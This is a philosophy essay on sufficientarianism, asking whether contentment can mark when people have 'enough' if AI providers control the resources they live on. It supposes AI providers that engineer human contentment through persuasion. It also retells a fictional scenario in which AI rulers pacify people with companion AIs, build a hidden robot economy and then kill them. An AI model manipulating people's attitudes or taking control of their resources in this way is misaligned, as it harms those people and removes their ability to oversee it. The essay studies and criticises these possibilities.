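# Contentment as a test of whether humans living beside AI providers have enough

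## The question of enough, and why contentment matters when AI systems provide

Sufficientarianism is the view that distributive justice, which concerns who should get what, requires each person to have enough. It allows some people to have far more than others as long as nobody falls short. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the view its best-known modern statement in a 1987 article and returned to it in his book *On Inequality* (2015). He thought that when the gap between rich and poor seems wrong, the problem is usually how little the poor have. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the position is that people should have enough for lives they could reasonably regard as satisfying.

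Many ordinary policies already aim to ensure that people have enough. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, connects this view with the common belief that a state should meet its citizens' basic needs and secure adequate health care, education and safety. If a poverty line marks what is enough, a government that lifts every household over it has done what sufficiency requires, even if incomes above the line grow more unequal.

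It is hard to say how much is enough. Some philosophers judge it by freedom from deprivation, others by autonomy or a flourishing life. Frankfurt, and after him the political theorist Robert Huseby, judged it by the person's own attitude. On this view, roughly, a person has enough when they have no reasonable discontent with what they have. The proposal faces a new difficulty when AI systems supply what people live on, because whoever controls the supplies may also be able to influence people's attitude toward them.

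### What a threshold does

A sufficiency threshold is the level at which a person has enough, so that their claim to more ends or weakens. A person's holdings are the goods, services, powers and options they actually have. These include food and shelter, as well as the ability to move house, turn down an offer or take part in a decision.

Suppose a single number can measure what each person has, and the threshold is 100. Ana has 90 and Ben has 130. Ten more units become available. Ana's claim to them comes first because she is below the threshold and Ben is above it. She receives them and now has 100.

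If ten more units arrive, an egalitarian, who wants to narrow the gap, would still give them to Ana, since Ben is 30 ahead of her. So would a prioritarian, who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A sufficientarian may have no preference, because Ana and Ben both now have enough. All three would have given Ana the first ten units, so they disagree only about the second ten.

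Ana's claim at 100 depends on the version of sufficientarianism. Timmer recounts that since an influential 2007 article by Paula Casal, philosophers have usually built the view from two theses. The first is the positive thesis, that having enough is morally valuable. The second is either the negative thesis, that no further distributive principle applies once people have enough, or the shift thesis, that the reasons for benefiting them further change at that point. Ana has no claim of distributive justice to any of the second ten units under the negative thesis, but she may have one under the shift thesis, perhaps a weaker one or one that rests on different grounds. For instance, equality could start to matter once people have enough.

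Versions also differ in how much priority they give to people below the threshold. If the first choice were instead between ten units for Ana and two hundred for Ben, absolute priority (philosophers call it lexical) would mean that Ana should get the ten units, however large Ben's gain and even if there were a thousand Bens. If the priority is weighted, a big enough gain for Ben can outweigh Ana's.

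Timmer also collects the standard objections, and two of them matter for deciding where to set a threshold and how to live with it. Casal imagined a hospital where every patient already has enough medicine, food and comfort. A large donation then pays for fine meals, films and rooms for visitors, and the administrators arbitrarily give all of it to a few patients. That seems unfair, yet under the negative thesis nobody has a complaint. Timmer replies that the case counts against the negative thesis but not against the idea of a threshold. This seems right, because the shift thesis lets a sufficientarian condemn the administrators. Richard Arneson's objection is harder to answer. He argued that welfare and agency come in degrees, and that no single degree stands out as the one where the demands of justice should change. Someone who sets the threshold at 100 has to explain why it isn't 95 or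 140. Contentment is appealing partly because it offers an answer, placing the threshold where the person stops wanting to get more.

### The supposed situation

Suppose that AI systems control most of the resources people live on. Human work earns little or nothing, so people depend on what the systems supply. A provider is an AI system, or a group of them, that controls those resources and decides how much people receive. Someone has to judge whether people have enough. It might be the people themselves, a body set up to watch over their interests, or the provider, which would then be judging its own performance.

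This section supposes that AI systems provide for humans. In 2026 people, firms and states own the land, the power stations, the data centres and the companies that build AI systems. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that United States law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, and that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have gone further and banned such recognition. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) says that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, which cannot own or transfer assets in their own right. But the AI Frontiers article concedes that a sufficiently powerful system might amass wealth without any legal status, so it makes sense to define a provider by what it controls and leave open what it owns.

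Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model an economy whose output depends on physical capital, including computers and robots, and on cognitive work, which humans or AI systems can do. In their model, as long as some essential tasks still need a human, human work is scarce and keeps a substantial share of income, however good machines become at everything else. Once AI systems can do every essential task, the share of income going to human work tends towards zero and the share going to physical capital tends towards one. People's income then depends on what they own or on what a government redistributes. Ownership is already very uneven. The paper cites US figures on the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything: 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and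 above 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

Humans still own the AI companies at this stage, but Growiec and colleagues consider two further ones. In the first, a dual human-TAI (transformative AI) economy, the systems manage their own proceeds, either because their human managers gave them the authority under competitive pressure or because they took it by force. They still respect human property, and the two economies run side by side while the human one shrinks as a share of the total. In the last stage, the TAI economy, the systems control all physical capital and decide human incomes, which could be zero. Growiec and colleagues leave this stage out of their policy survey and assume that humanity avoids it, because human-designed taxes and transfers would no longer matter.

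The supposed situation resembles that last stage, except that the provider supplies people well enough to make it sensible to ask whether they have enough. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a similar possibility, which it calls relative disempowerment. Humans keep considerable wealth in absolute terms, through shares or public payments, while AI systems control a growing part of the economy and make more and more of its decisions. Living standards need not fall below today's, but people become less able to direct resources towards ends they choose. Since a person's holdings include their powers, this is a loss of holdings even if everyone has a warm house and plenty of food.

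It is unclear how likely any of this is. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) treats the economy after human-level AI as a class of scenarios and does not predict when it will arrive. The same caution is appropriate when discussing AI providers. The question of enough can be worth asking even if AI systems never provide for people in this way, just as thought experiments about desert islands have been useful to people who never expected to live on one.

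Economists of AI more often ask about inequality than about whether people have enough. Growiec and colleagues, for example, measure inequality by the variance of incomes. They find that a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, is neutral before accounting for who pays for it, because adding the same sum to every income leaves the gaps unchanged. A sufficientarian would first ask whether the payment takes anyone over the threshold. If Ana and Ben each receive ten units at the start, the gap between them stays at 40, but Ana now has enough.

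### What makes contentment attractive here, and what exposes it

Contentment, in Frankfurt's sense, means having no active interest in getting more, even if more would be welcome. Reasonable discontent is dissatisfaction with one's share that one has good reason to feel, whether or not one feels it. A tenant who has never heard that her neighbours pay half as much rent as she does may be content and still have good reason not to be. Under an attitude-only test, whether people have enough depends only on whether they are content, not on whether they have good reason to be discontented.

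An advantage of using contentment as a test is that whoever applies it has to ask the people who live on the supplies. Otherwise someone else, probably the provider, would work out what they need. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that advanced AI models might understand human needs better than present institutions do, and points out that people do not always want or even recognise what would serve them best in the long run. Even if both points are true, asking people whether they are content gives them a part in a judgement that the provider would otherwise make alone, deciding both what they need and whether it has met that need.

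The contentment test also doesn't require comparing what humans have with what the provider has, so it can leave open whether an AI system can be well or badly off. Judging whether humans and AI systems have fair shares relative to each other would require settling that question first. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) has to explicitly assign welfare status in his economic model before he can say what an efficient outcome would be.

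Comparison still matters in one case, when people have to compete for something. In *Why Equality Matters*, a critical review of Frankfurt's book, Mitchell points out Frankfurt's own admission that how much money is enough for one competitor depends on how much the others have. Mitchell adds that where money buys social standing, the poorest are shut out whatever their absolute income. A provider's wealth would directly affect whether humans had enough money if they had to bid against it for land or energy, but not if it simply supplied their housing and power, though people might still compare themselves with one another.

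A provider with other uses for its resources would also presumably find it much easier to keep people content than to divide everything equally among them, and people who depend on its continued willingness have some reason to care about that. Suppose a provider controls a million units and supplies a thousand people, each of whom is content with 100. Keeping them content takes 100,000 units, a tenth of what it has. If its resources grow a hundredfold and the people's wants stay the same, that share falls to a thousandth. An equal division among the same thousand people would give each of them 1,000 units at first and 100,000 later.

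The calculation assumes that wants stay the same, but they change. Mitchell cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people often lower their hopes to match their expectations and settle for less because they think it is all they can get or deserve. A want that has shrunk or shifted because a person's options are poor is called an adaptive preference, and it can form without anyone intending it. Wants can also grow, and Mitchell gives advertising and great wealth as conditions in which people refuse to be satisfied with what is plainly enough.

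A provider might be able to change a person's attitudes on purpose. A person who has holdings *h* and would be content with holdings *c* passes an attitude-only test when *h* is at least as large as *c*. If Ana has 80 units and would be content with 100, a provider can get her to pass by supplying another 20. It can get the same result by making her content with 80, for example through persuasion. Engineered contentment is contentment that another agent deliberately produces by changing a person's attitudes while leaving their holdings unchanged.

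Economists who write about advanced AI have noticed the same weakness in their own measures. A standard theorem of welfare economics says that, under certain conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem takes people's preferences as given. Perrier doubts that this assumption holds once AI systems may manipulate the settings in which people choose, and he holds that satisfying a preference someone else has induced does not do a person the same good as satisfying one they formed themselves. Ruan makes a similar point about systems that become very good at meeting wants they helped to create or to narrow. Neither is writing about sufficiency, but the worry applies there too, and arguably with more force, because a market economist can look at what people buy as well as what they say, whereas someone applying an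 attitude-only test can look only at the attitude.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes an extreme fictional case in which two AI systems win a war with the help of their human supporters and then rule the survivors. Life under them is pleasant and entertaining, and many people fall in love with AI companions that the rulers have deployed to keep them calm. Meanwhile, the rulers build a robot economy that does not need humans. The humans fail to notice because they no longer have the power to investigate such things, and the rulers eventually kill them all. The scenario is not evidence that anything like it will happen, but it describes a population that might well report, until quite late, that it had no active interest in getting more.

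## The case for contentment as the test

Most of Frankfurt's 1987 article, "Equality as a Moral Ideal", attacks the belief that economic equality matters for its own sake. In section VII he explains what matters instead, starting with two senses of the word "enough". A guest who covers her glass and says "enough" means that she has reached a limit and more wine would be unwelcome. Frankfurt uses the word in its other sense, to mean that a standard has been met, as when a cook looks into the flour jar and says there is enough for a loaf, though another kilo would do no harm.

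On Frankfurt's definition, a person has enough money if he is content with the sum he has, or if it is "reasonable for him to be content" with it. Frankfurt means that the person does not, or cannot reasonably, blame whatever is wrong in his life on having too little money. A grieving widow can have enough money and still find her life hard to bear, because she knows that more money would not help. A man who lies awake worrying about the rent does blame his lack of money, probably with good reason.

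Frankfurt was writing only about money. A provider would also control services, powers and options, and extending the definition to those means extending the condition about blame too. A woman with a full larder might resent having no say in how the provider runs her town. She doesn't think more money would help, but she blames her discontent on a lack of power, so in the wider sense she does not have enough.

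The standard is fairly high. Frankfurt distinguishes having enough from having just enough to get along, or to make life tolerable, because "people are not generally content with living on the brink". That is a generalisation about people's attitudes, so the standard stays high only as long as people are not content with living on the brink.

### Why a contented person need not seek more

People can be content while knowing that they would enjoy having more. *What Do 'Humans' Need?* (Davies, 2023) gives the example of someone who grew up eating vegetarian food and is content with it, though they know they would enjoy meat, perhaps more than their usual meals. Frankfurt thinks people can take the same attitude to satisfaction itself. They may know that they could be happier and still be satisfied with how satisfied they are.

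Philosophers call it satisficing when someone settles for something good enough even though more would be better. Davies distinguishes two kinds. In instrumental satisficing, a person settles because getting more would take too much time or money or carry too much risk. In pure satisficing, they settle because what they have satisfies them, without making any such calculation. Davies notes that many people regard pure satisficing as irrational, but Frankfurt defends it. He holds that being satisfied with how things are is itself a good reason for having little interest in changing them.

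Frankfurt's example is a man who deeply and happily loves a worthy woman. We don't usually criticise him for failing to find someone even better. Mulligan (2015), in *On Harry Frankfurt’s “Equality as a Moral Ideal”*, a short retrospective on the article, adds that the man would have no grounds for complaint even if he could have done better without any effort or sacrifice. The example is persuasive partly because it is about love, and there is something ugly about trading up from a partner. Someone who walked past a free hundred pounds would be more puzzling. But Frankfurt's contented person would pick the money up, though they wouldn't have gone looking for it.

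Instrumental satisficing makes contentment hard to use as a threshold. Davies points out that when people stop seeking more because it is risky or burdensome, others could often reduce the risk or burden. A tenant may stop asking for repairs because her landlord punishes complaints. From outside, she looks much like a tenant who is happy with her flat, and a test that only counts requests would treat the two alike.

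### Four readings of one clause

Under Frankfurt's definition, a person has enough if they are content or if it is reasonable for them to be content. Somebody who wants to apply the definition has to choose between these, but Frankfurt says in footnote 24 that the choice makes no difference to his argument. He is right, because he is arguing against equality, and neither attitude requires a comparison with other people's money. He could also leave the matter open because, as the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports, he insisted that his arguments had no political implications.

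Readers interpret Frankfurt's standard differently. A set of course notes from Pomona College interprets him as mainly having a subjective measure in mind, since he mostly talks about being satisfied, and as hedging by adding "reasonably". Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt’s “Doctrine of Sufficiency” Sufficient?*, takes the standard to be reasonable contentment throughout.

Two invented cases show how much the choice matters. Mara lives in one damp room, eats twice a day and cannot afford a doctor for a chest infection, yet she has no active interest in getting more. Leo owns four houses and thinks about little except getting a fifth. The example assumes that Mara has good reason to be discontented with what she has and that Leo has none.

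| Reading | A person has enough when | Mara | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | they are content | enough | not enough |
| Reasonable | they have no good reason to be discontented | not enough | enough |
| Either | they are content, or have no good reason to be discontented | enough | enough |
| Both | they are content, and have no good reason to be discontented | not enough | not enough |

The actual reading, which is the attitude-only test, gives the worst result, because under it Leo has a claim to his fifth house and Mara has no claim to a doctor. Frankfurt's "or", taken literally, produces the either reading, under which Leo loses his claim but Mara still has none. Under the both reading, Mara and Leo are both short of something, though one might reply that Leo's shortage is his own affair. Only the reasonable reading classifies both people as most of us would. Its drawback is that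 somebody has to judge Mara's reasons when she won't raise the matter herself, and part of the appeal of contentment was that it left the judgement to the people concerned.

The formula "no reasonable discontent" doesn't settle the question, because it is ambiguous in ordinary English. It could mean that the person has no good reason to be discontented, whatever they feel. That is the reasonable reading, and it follows if reasonable discontent need not be felt. The formula could also mean that the person feels no discontent of the reasonable kind. That is the either reading, since it says that the person is either not discontented or not right to be. Mara passes on this reading because she feels no discontent, and Leo passes because his discontent, though real, is unreasonable. A provider that promised to leave nobody with reasonable discontent could keep its promise to Mara in this second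 sense without sending a doctor.

Saying that it is reasonable for someone to be content is weaker than saying that it would be unreasonable for them to be discontented. A nurse with a small, sound flat and no garden might reasonably be content, but she might just as reasonably mind not having a garden. Suppose that contentment becomes reasonable at 80 units of holdings and discontent stops being reasonable at 120. Frankfurt's phrase "reasonable for him to be content" puts the threshold for having enough at 80. His explanation in terms of blame puts it nearer 120, since it requires that the person cannot reasonably trace their troubles to a lack of money. The phrase "no reasonable discontent" puts it at 120. Between 80 and 120, it seems natural to let the nurse's own attitude decide whether she has enough. This keeps some of her authority over the question without extending it so far down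 the scale that it counts against Mara.

The readings also differ in what persuasion can achieve. On the actual and either readings, a provider can bring a discontented person over the threshold by changing her attitude alone. On the other two, it has to remove her reasons for discontent, which usually lie in her holdings. Some reasons, though, depend on what she cares about. If a provider talked Mara out of an old ambition to travel, she might no longer have any reason to mind that she can't. The infection would remain a reason for discontent whatever anyone said to her.

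### Why start from the person's own attitude

Frankfurt's case for contentment grew out of a complaint about egalitarians. He called caring about equality for its own sake alienating, because it distracts people from finding out what they care about and what would satisfy them. Chung therefore treats differences in the threshold from person to person as integral to the doctrine. How much is enough depends on a person's aims and circumstances, which a single sum for everyone would ignore.

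Mulligan illustrates the point with Sophie, who plans her life around having a certain amount of some good. Through talent and effort she gets exactly that amount, and she is content until she discovers that Bill has more, although nothing in her plan has failed. Bill wanted more of the good and gave up more to get it, and the rest of his life may be a mess. Sophie learns very little about how well she is doing by comparing herself with Bill on this one good.

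He also cites psychological research in which perfectionists die younger, suffer more from depression and have worse sex lives, and perfectionist academics publish less and worse work than their colleagues. This supports the claim that people do better when they can settle for good enough, but it doesn't show what they are owed. If an employer underpays his staff, the fact that the contented ones live longer doesn't justify their low wages.

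A defender of contentment must also answer Arneson's objection that no single degree of well-being stands out as the threshold. Hiebert (2015), in *Is Sufficientarianism Sufficient?*, holds that sufficientarianism needs a threshold that is both precise and objective. She considers a range of candidates and concludes that none is adequate, although she thinks thresholds are still useful as practical policy targets.

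Davies thinks contentment can meet the objection. As he describes it, two people just either side of a threshold differ only slightly in their circumstances, so treating them very differently requires a moral reason. Philosophers have usually looked for that reason in goods that every human being needs. Bare subsistence is one, but it is too low a threshold, because it would make everything beyond survival a luxury. Many have therefore turned to autonomy, roughly the ability to form and pursue a plan for one's own life. A person who barely has this ability is in a very different position from one who narrowly lacks it.

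But autonomy isn't universal. Davies stresses that many people with cognitive disabilities form plans and deeply value their independence. Some people with severe disabilities, however, form few or no long-term goals, and they can still live well, for instance because they are happy or belong to loving families. If having enough requires autonomy, these people can never have enough. One could reply that moving them closer to autonomy still helps them. Davies asks why it would, if they will never reach the threshold and their lives go well or badly for other reasons.

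Contentment, by contrast, is possible for people with very different needs. Davies regards being content with one's life as a morally significant achievement, and one that a small change in circumstances can bring about. He claims only that it gives a non-arbitrary way of distinguishing between people along one dimension, subjective satisfaction, and he allows that there may still be reasons to benefit people who are already content.

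This answers about half of what Hiebert asks for. Contentment clearly matters to the person who has it, so a threshold based on it doesn't look arbitrary. It is much less clear that the threshold is sharp, because active interest in getting more can be faint or strong, and it can disappear in summer and return when the heating bill arrives.

It is also uncertain whether Frankfurt's contentment suits the people Davies is most concerned about. If it means taking a positive view of one's situation as a whole, then somebody who cannot step back from their life can never be content. If it means only lacking a desire for more, such a person may count as content automatically, even when they are miserable. Davies sees this problem and turns to contentment as a relaxed, gentle and pleasant feeling, the sort that comes when one has no immediate worries and is absorbed in something enjoyable. People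 can feel this without stepping back from their lives. But they can also feel it without having Frankfurt's attitude, as when someone enjoys a contented afternoon by a river in the middle of a campaign for higher wages. The feeling suits people who cannot plan their lives, but Davies agrees with Huseby that having it is not sufficient for having what justice requires.

### An upper threshold, and a lower one beneath it

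Huseby's theory has two thresholds, and contentment is the upper one. As Davies reports it, Huseby's contented person may still desire more but is satisfied with the overall quality of their life, and must be content for good reason. Huseby placed the lower threshold at subsistence in 2010 and explained it through basic needs in 2020.

A single threshold would have to mark both where claims of justice weaken or end and where a person's need becomes especially urgent. Contentment can plausibly mark the first. If it also marked the second, everyone who was not yet content would be a matter of urgent concern, including many dissatisfied people with well-paid jobs. Davies accepts the two thresholds but would base the lower one on attitudes as well, setting it where people find their lives intolerable. He means that their circumstances crush them, for example by wearing them down emotionally or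 making them wonder whether life is worth living, but they need not be literally unable to go on.

Chung shows what happens without a lower threshold. He starts from Frankfurt's example of ten people who have 40 units of a resource between them and each need 5 to survive. If they share it equally, each gets 4 and all ten die, whereas giving 5 units each to eight people would save those eight. Frankfurt used the example to argue against equality, and recommended distributing scarce resources so that as many people as possible have enough. But Chung points out that 5 units are not enough by Frankfurt's own definition, since they only keep a person alive.

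So Chung gives each of the ten a level at which they would be reasonably content. Three need 6 units, two need 7, and the rest need 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Making as many people content as possible means starting with the people who need least: 6 + 6 + 6 + 7 + 7 + 8 = 40. Six people are content and four die. Two of those four could have lived on what the six received beyond what they needed to survive.

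He finds the same fault in a case Frankfurt took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family with one healthy, happy child and one with a painful disability is choosing between the city and the suburbs. In the city, the disabled child could get treatment that would make him less miserable, though not happy, and the healthy child would dislike it there. In the suburbs, the healthy child would thrive and the disabled child would go without treatment. Frankfurt agreed with Nagel that the disabled child's need is more urgent, and thought that sufficiency explained why. But counting contented children favors the suburbs, where one child would be content, over the city, where neither would be.

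Chung concedes that Huseby's two thresholds handle the case of the ten people, because those below the survival line get strong priority, but objects that the theory wastes resources. In Chung's example, one person has 7 units and is content, another has nothing and needs 5 to live, and one unit is spare. Huseby gives people below the upper threshold absolute priority over people above it, so the unit must go to the person with nothing, who dies anyway.

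Davies (2022) gives a good answer in *The Prospects for 'Prospect Utilitarianism'*, a reply to a later paper by Chung. He says sufficientarians care about resources only as a means to benefits, so someone whom a resource would not help has no claim to it, however badly off they are. On this view, the spare unit can go to the person who would benefit from it. Davies also quotes Huseby's 2010 statement that a shortfall is worse "the farther from a sufficient level a person is" and the more people fall short, which gives a reason to save eight people rather than six.

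Chung's cases therefore count against the rule of maximising the number of contented people. Contentment could still be the point at which claims weaken, as long as something else protects people who are far from it. A provider would face Chung's choice only if it lacked the resources to keep everyone both alive and content. If such a provider measured its success by the number of contented people, it would have a reason to begin with those who were easiest to please.

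### Expensive tastes

In Chung's example, Andy is content with 6 units and Jay needs 12. If Jay has luxurious habits, the theory seems to reward him for them. It seems unfair to work as hard for Jay's contentment as for Andy's, and even more unfair to use twice as many units on it.

Davies first sets aside the desire to be above other people. Someone who cannot bear not being the richest person in the world, or not having great power over others, has a preference that nobody else has any reason to satisfy. The harder cases are people who just want a lot, such as three or four foreign holidays a year by plane, or the heating at 30°C. Wanting these things is not wrong in itself. Davies asks what to do when people say that life without such things is intolerable, and he offers three partial replies, which apply equally well to people who say they cannot be content.

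Satisfying someone who needs a lot to be content usually means failing several people who need less, which is normally a reason not to do it. This objection works when resources are scarce, but it has little force when a provider has plenty to spare and could heat Jay's house to 30°C without noticeably affecting anyone else.

Another reply ranks claims by how hard it would be for the person to change their preferences. It puts someone whose illness makes ordinary life expensive ahead of someone who could get used to a cooler house. That seems right in present conditions, but an AI system might be able to change people's wants quickly and painlessly. Jay's claim to his heating would then weaken, and so would a grandmother's claim to live near her grandchildren if the system could talk her out of minding the distance. The ranking therefore needs some way to decide which wants people ought to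 change, beyond how easily they could change them.

Davies's remaining reply is that a policymaker can demand more proof from people who appear to have everything they need, because they may exaggerate, lie or fail to think about how much worse life could be. This catches insincere claims, but Jay may be sincere.

On the reasonable reading, if Jay has no good reason to be discontented in a house at 20°C, he has enough there, and his discontent gives him no claim to more. It is then difficult to say which reasons are good. Most people would agree about the heating, but fewer would agree about a pianist who says she cannot be content without a concert grand.

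### What having enough consists in, and what is evidence of it

People who defend contentment as the test may be claiming that contentment is what having enough *consists in*, so that a contented person has enough whatever else is true of them. Or they may be claiming that contentment is *evidence* of having enough, as a normal temperature is evidence of health. Frankfurt makes the first claim, at least if his definition is read as being about actual contentment, since he is explaining what it means to say that a person has enough. Davies comes close to the second when he calls frequent feelings of contentment a "reliable if not infallible marker" of having much of what one needs and wants.

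If having enough consists in being content, a person's own view should carry a lot of weight, because they can hardly be wrong about their needs in the way a patient can be wrong about a diagnosis. But Mitchell asks why, if contentment is so malleable, we should think it morally valuable in itself, let alone a suitable master goal for distributive justice. Frankfurt, as Mitchell reports, accepts that less is sufficient for someone who has come to want less. Someone who treats contentment as evidence of having enough doesn't have to accept this. They can say that the evidence has become misleading when a person's attitude changes but their circumstances don't.

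How good the evidence is depends on how much more often people are content when they have what they need than when they lack it. Suppose that half of a population has what it needs. Of these people 80 per cent are content, as are 20 per cent of the others. The probability that a contented person has what they need is then

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Learning that someone is content has raised the probability that they have enough from 50 per cent to 80. If somebody then persuades the whole population so well that 90 per cent of both those who have enough and those who don't are content, the same calculation gives 0.45 / 0.9, or 50 per cent again. Contentment is now more common, but it no longer helps us tell who has enough.

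Davies takes a position in between, on which contentment is part of having enough but not the whole of it. He treats it as one of several kinds of sufficiency that cannot fully substitute for one another. He thinks that people capable of autonomy need both autonomy and a life they find tolerable, and that neither makes up for the lack of the other. He admits that he has no good answer when the state must choose between protecting autonomy and making a life tolerable. Davies also mentions the philosopher Nicole Hassoun, who uses contentment as a negative test. If you would not be content with another person's life, you should not regard that life as minimally good. Davies takes this to be a rule of thumb, not a threshold. The test gives the right answer about Mara without consulting her, because it depends on whether the rest of us would be content in the damp room.

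On the reasonable reading, a person's contentment is mostly evidence of whether they have enough. Mara knows things about her life that no observer does, such as how much the damp bothers her and what her days are like, so her contentment is some reason to think her circumstances are better than they look, but not enough to outweigh an untreated chest infection. The nurse without a garden could reasonably be content or discontented, so her contentment may not be evidence of anything further, and whether she has enough may depend only on whether she minds not having one.

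## The objection that people adjust to having little

Mara, the woman in the damp room, has enough on two of the four readings of Frankfurt's definition simply because she is content. Many philosophers would discount her contentment if she had merely got used to having little, but they disagree about what is wrong with getting used to it, and their objections challenge different parts of the contentment test. Some object to how her wants changed, others to what she now puts up with, and others to the injustice that left her so little to hope for.

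### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster (1982), in "Sour grapes", named this kind of change in wants after the fable. His book *Sour Grapes*, published a year later, presents the fox as a puzzle for utilitarians who measure welfare by whether people get what they want. They would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since he doesn't want them, but he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. The attitude-only test would lead to the equally odd conclusion that the fox has enough grapes, though he has none.

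According to Elster, people find it hard to live with wanting many things they cannot get. Something like a drive relieves the tension by shrinking the want without the person noticing. He contrasts this with deliberate character planning, in which a person sees that they are frustrated, understands why and sets out to change their wants, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Suppose a clerk misses a promotion she had set her heart on. Her wants have adapted if she finds herself thinking that the top job isn't worth having anyway, whereas she has planned her character if she takes up the things that a less demanding job leaves time for. The adapted want is therefore faulty because of how it arose, though the want itself may be sensible and the top job may really be dreadful.

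People who plan their characters usually make the best of what is available, whereas people whose wants adapt usually disparage what is not. Adaptation also tends to overshoot, making people meeker than their circumstances require. If Ana has 80 units and her wants adapt exactly, she will be content with 80 and will mind if a provider takes 10 away. If her wants overshoot, so that she would be content with 65, the provider can take 15 before she minds. But these are only tendencies. In general, as Elster says, one can tell adaptation from planning only by looking at how the want formed, which an attitude-only test does not examine.

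Elster offers a rough sign for telling adaptation from learning, which is whether the new preference reverses when the person returns to his old situation. Amartya Sen had suggested that a farm labourer's reluctance to move to a better-paid city job might deserve less weight if his tastes would change once he moved. Elster asks why they would change. If the labourer learns what city life is like and comes to prefer it, going back to the farm will not by itself undo that preference, and it deserves more weight because he now knows both lives. If he has only resigned himself to the city, he will resign himself to the farm again when he returns. The sign is fallible, since addiction can also change people's wants permanently. Someone whose preferences adjust to his situation in both directions would end up approving of whatever we did to him, so there would be no point in consulting his preferences.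 If contentment adjusts to holdings in the same way, so does the sufficiency threshold, and Ana would have enough at 80, then at 60, then at 40, once she got used to each amount.

The same trouble arises for freedom. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin objected to defining freedom as being able to do what one wants, because someone could then make people free by conditioning them out of any want he had decided not to satisfy. Berlin therefore gave less weight to people's actual wants and more to the freedom to do things they might come to want. Elster would still define freedom by what people want, but would count only autonomous wants, roughly those that are properly the person's own. He admits that he can't say what makes a want autonomous and can only list ways in which non-autonomous wants form.

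Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that the objection is incomplete without an account of autonomy, because we can't otherwise say why the fox's change of heart is bad and the Stoic's is not. Colburn considers three ways to distinguish them. Adaptation can't be bad just because it has a cause, since character planning presumably has causes too. Nor can it be bad just because it is unconscious, or getting hungry would threaten our autonomy. The third suggestion is that in character planning, people's preferences about what to prefer shape their other preferences, whereas in adaptation a drive does. Colburn answers this with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to value obedience. She would rather not wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient preferences, so she unconsciously suppresses her reluctance. Her preference about what to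 prefer has shaped her other preferences, yet she hardly seems more autonomous for it.

He himself proposes that adaptation is bad because it depends on covert influence, in which the person is necessarily unaware of what explains their preference. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he recognised that he thinks so only because he can't reach them, whereas the Stoic can explain her wants openly and still have them. This seems the most promising account of what is wrong with the cause, because it applies to the fox without casting doubt on hunger.

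Adaptation in Elster's sense comes from the person who adapts, even when someone else benefits from it. Rulers gain when their subjects are content with little, but the subjects are content because they could not bear permanent frustration. Drawing on the historian Paul Veyne's study of authority in classical antiquity, Elster doubts that rulers can produce this resignation on purpose, though their behaviour may produce it unintentionally. An AI provider could likewise benefit from people wanting less without having engineered their contentment.

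Elster's objection defeats the "actual" and "either" readings, on which contentment is sufficient however it arose. It also applies to the "reasonable" reading when someone's reasons come from her own wishes. That reading lets the nurse's attitude decide whether she has enough without a garden, even if she stopped wanting one only because she could never get it, which is a case of sour grapes. The objection doesn't affect the "reasonable" reading when someone's reasons come from a chest infection.

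### Deprivation and unjust custom

*Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) distinguishes Elster's charge that adapted preferences are not autonomous from an objection by Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Sen and Nussbaum judge how well people's lives are going by their capabilities, meaning what they can actually do and be.

In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), Sen describes people whose lives are so hard that they learn to take pleasure in small mercies. His examples include a beggar without hope, a landless labourer in precarious work and a housewife dominated by her husband. They may suppress their suffering because they have to carry on, and Sen thinks it would be a serious moral mistake to judge their losses to be as small as their feelings suggest. He objects mainly to what these people put up with. A labourer who is undernourished and cannot read is still deprived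 of food and education, whether his small wants came from a drive, a sermon or careful thought.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* defines adaptation broadly, as subjective well-being higher than a person's circumstances warrant, and treats sour grapes as one form of it. This definition covers Sen's labourer, but applying it requires someone to judge how much contentment his circumstances warrant.

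Nussbaum pays more attention to why people's options are so poor. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala, where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were. Nussbaum also describes women in a village in Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently, and then they began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor. Many such women had never formed a desire for more, so unlike the fox they have no earlier want to recover.

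Nussbaum accepts some kinds of adaptation. A child who dreams of flying like a bird gives up the wish as she learns what human bodies can do, and there is no reason to regret that. Jayamma's case is different because an unjust custom put equal pay out of her reach. Nussbaum tells such cases apart using a list of central capabilities that she thinks every person is owed.

The villagers became less content as they began to see what they lacked. Elster mentions a finding that American servicemen were more frustrated about promotion where their chances were better, and suggests that good chances may release people from adaptive preferences. The attitude-only test implies that the villagers had enough before the programme arrived and did not have enough afterwards, although they had lost nothing.

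Sen and Nussbaum both refute the actual and either readings. Sen does not refute the reasonable reading, provided that undernourishment is a good reason for discontent whatever the labourer thinks of it. Nussbaum's examples challenge even that reading, because whoever applies it has to judge which complaints are reasonable. Where unequal pay is the custom, employers, husbands and perhaps the women themselves may say that a woman has no good reason to expect a man's wage. By their standards, Jayamma has no reasonable discontent. The reasonable reading works only if its standard of what is reasonable comes from somewhere other than the custom in dispute. The same is true of the both reading, since it depends on people's reasons as well as their contentment.

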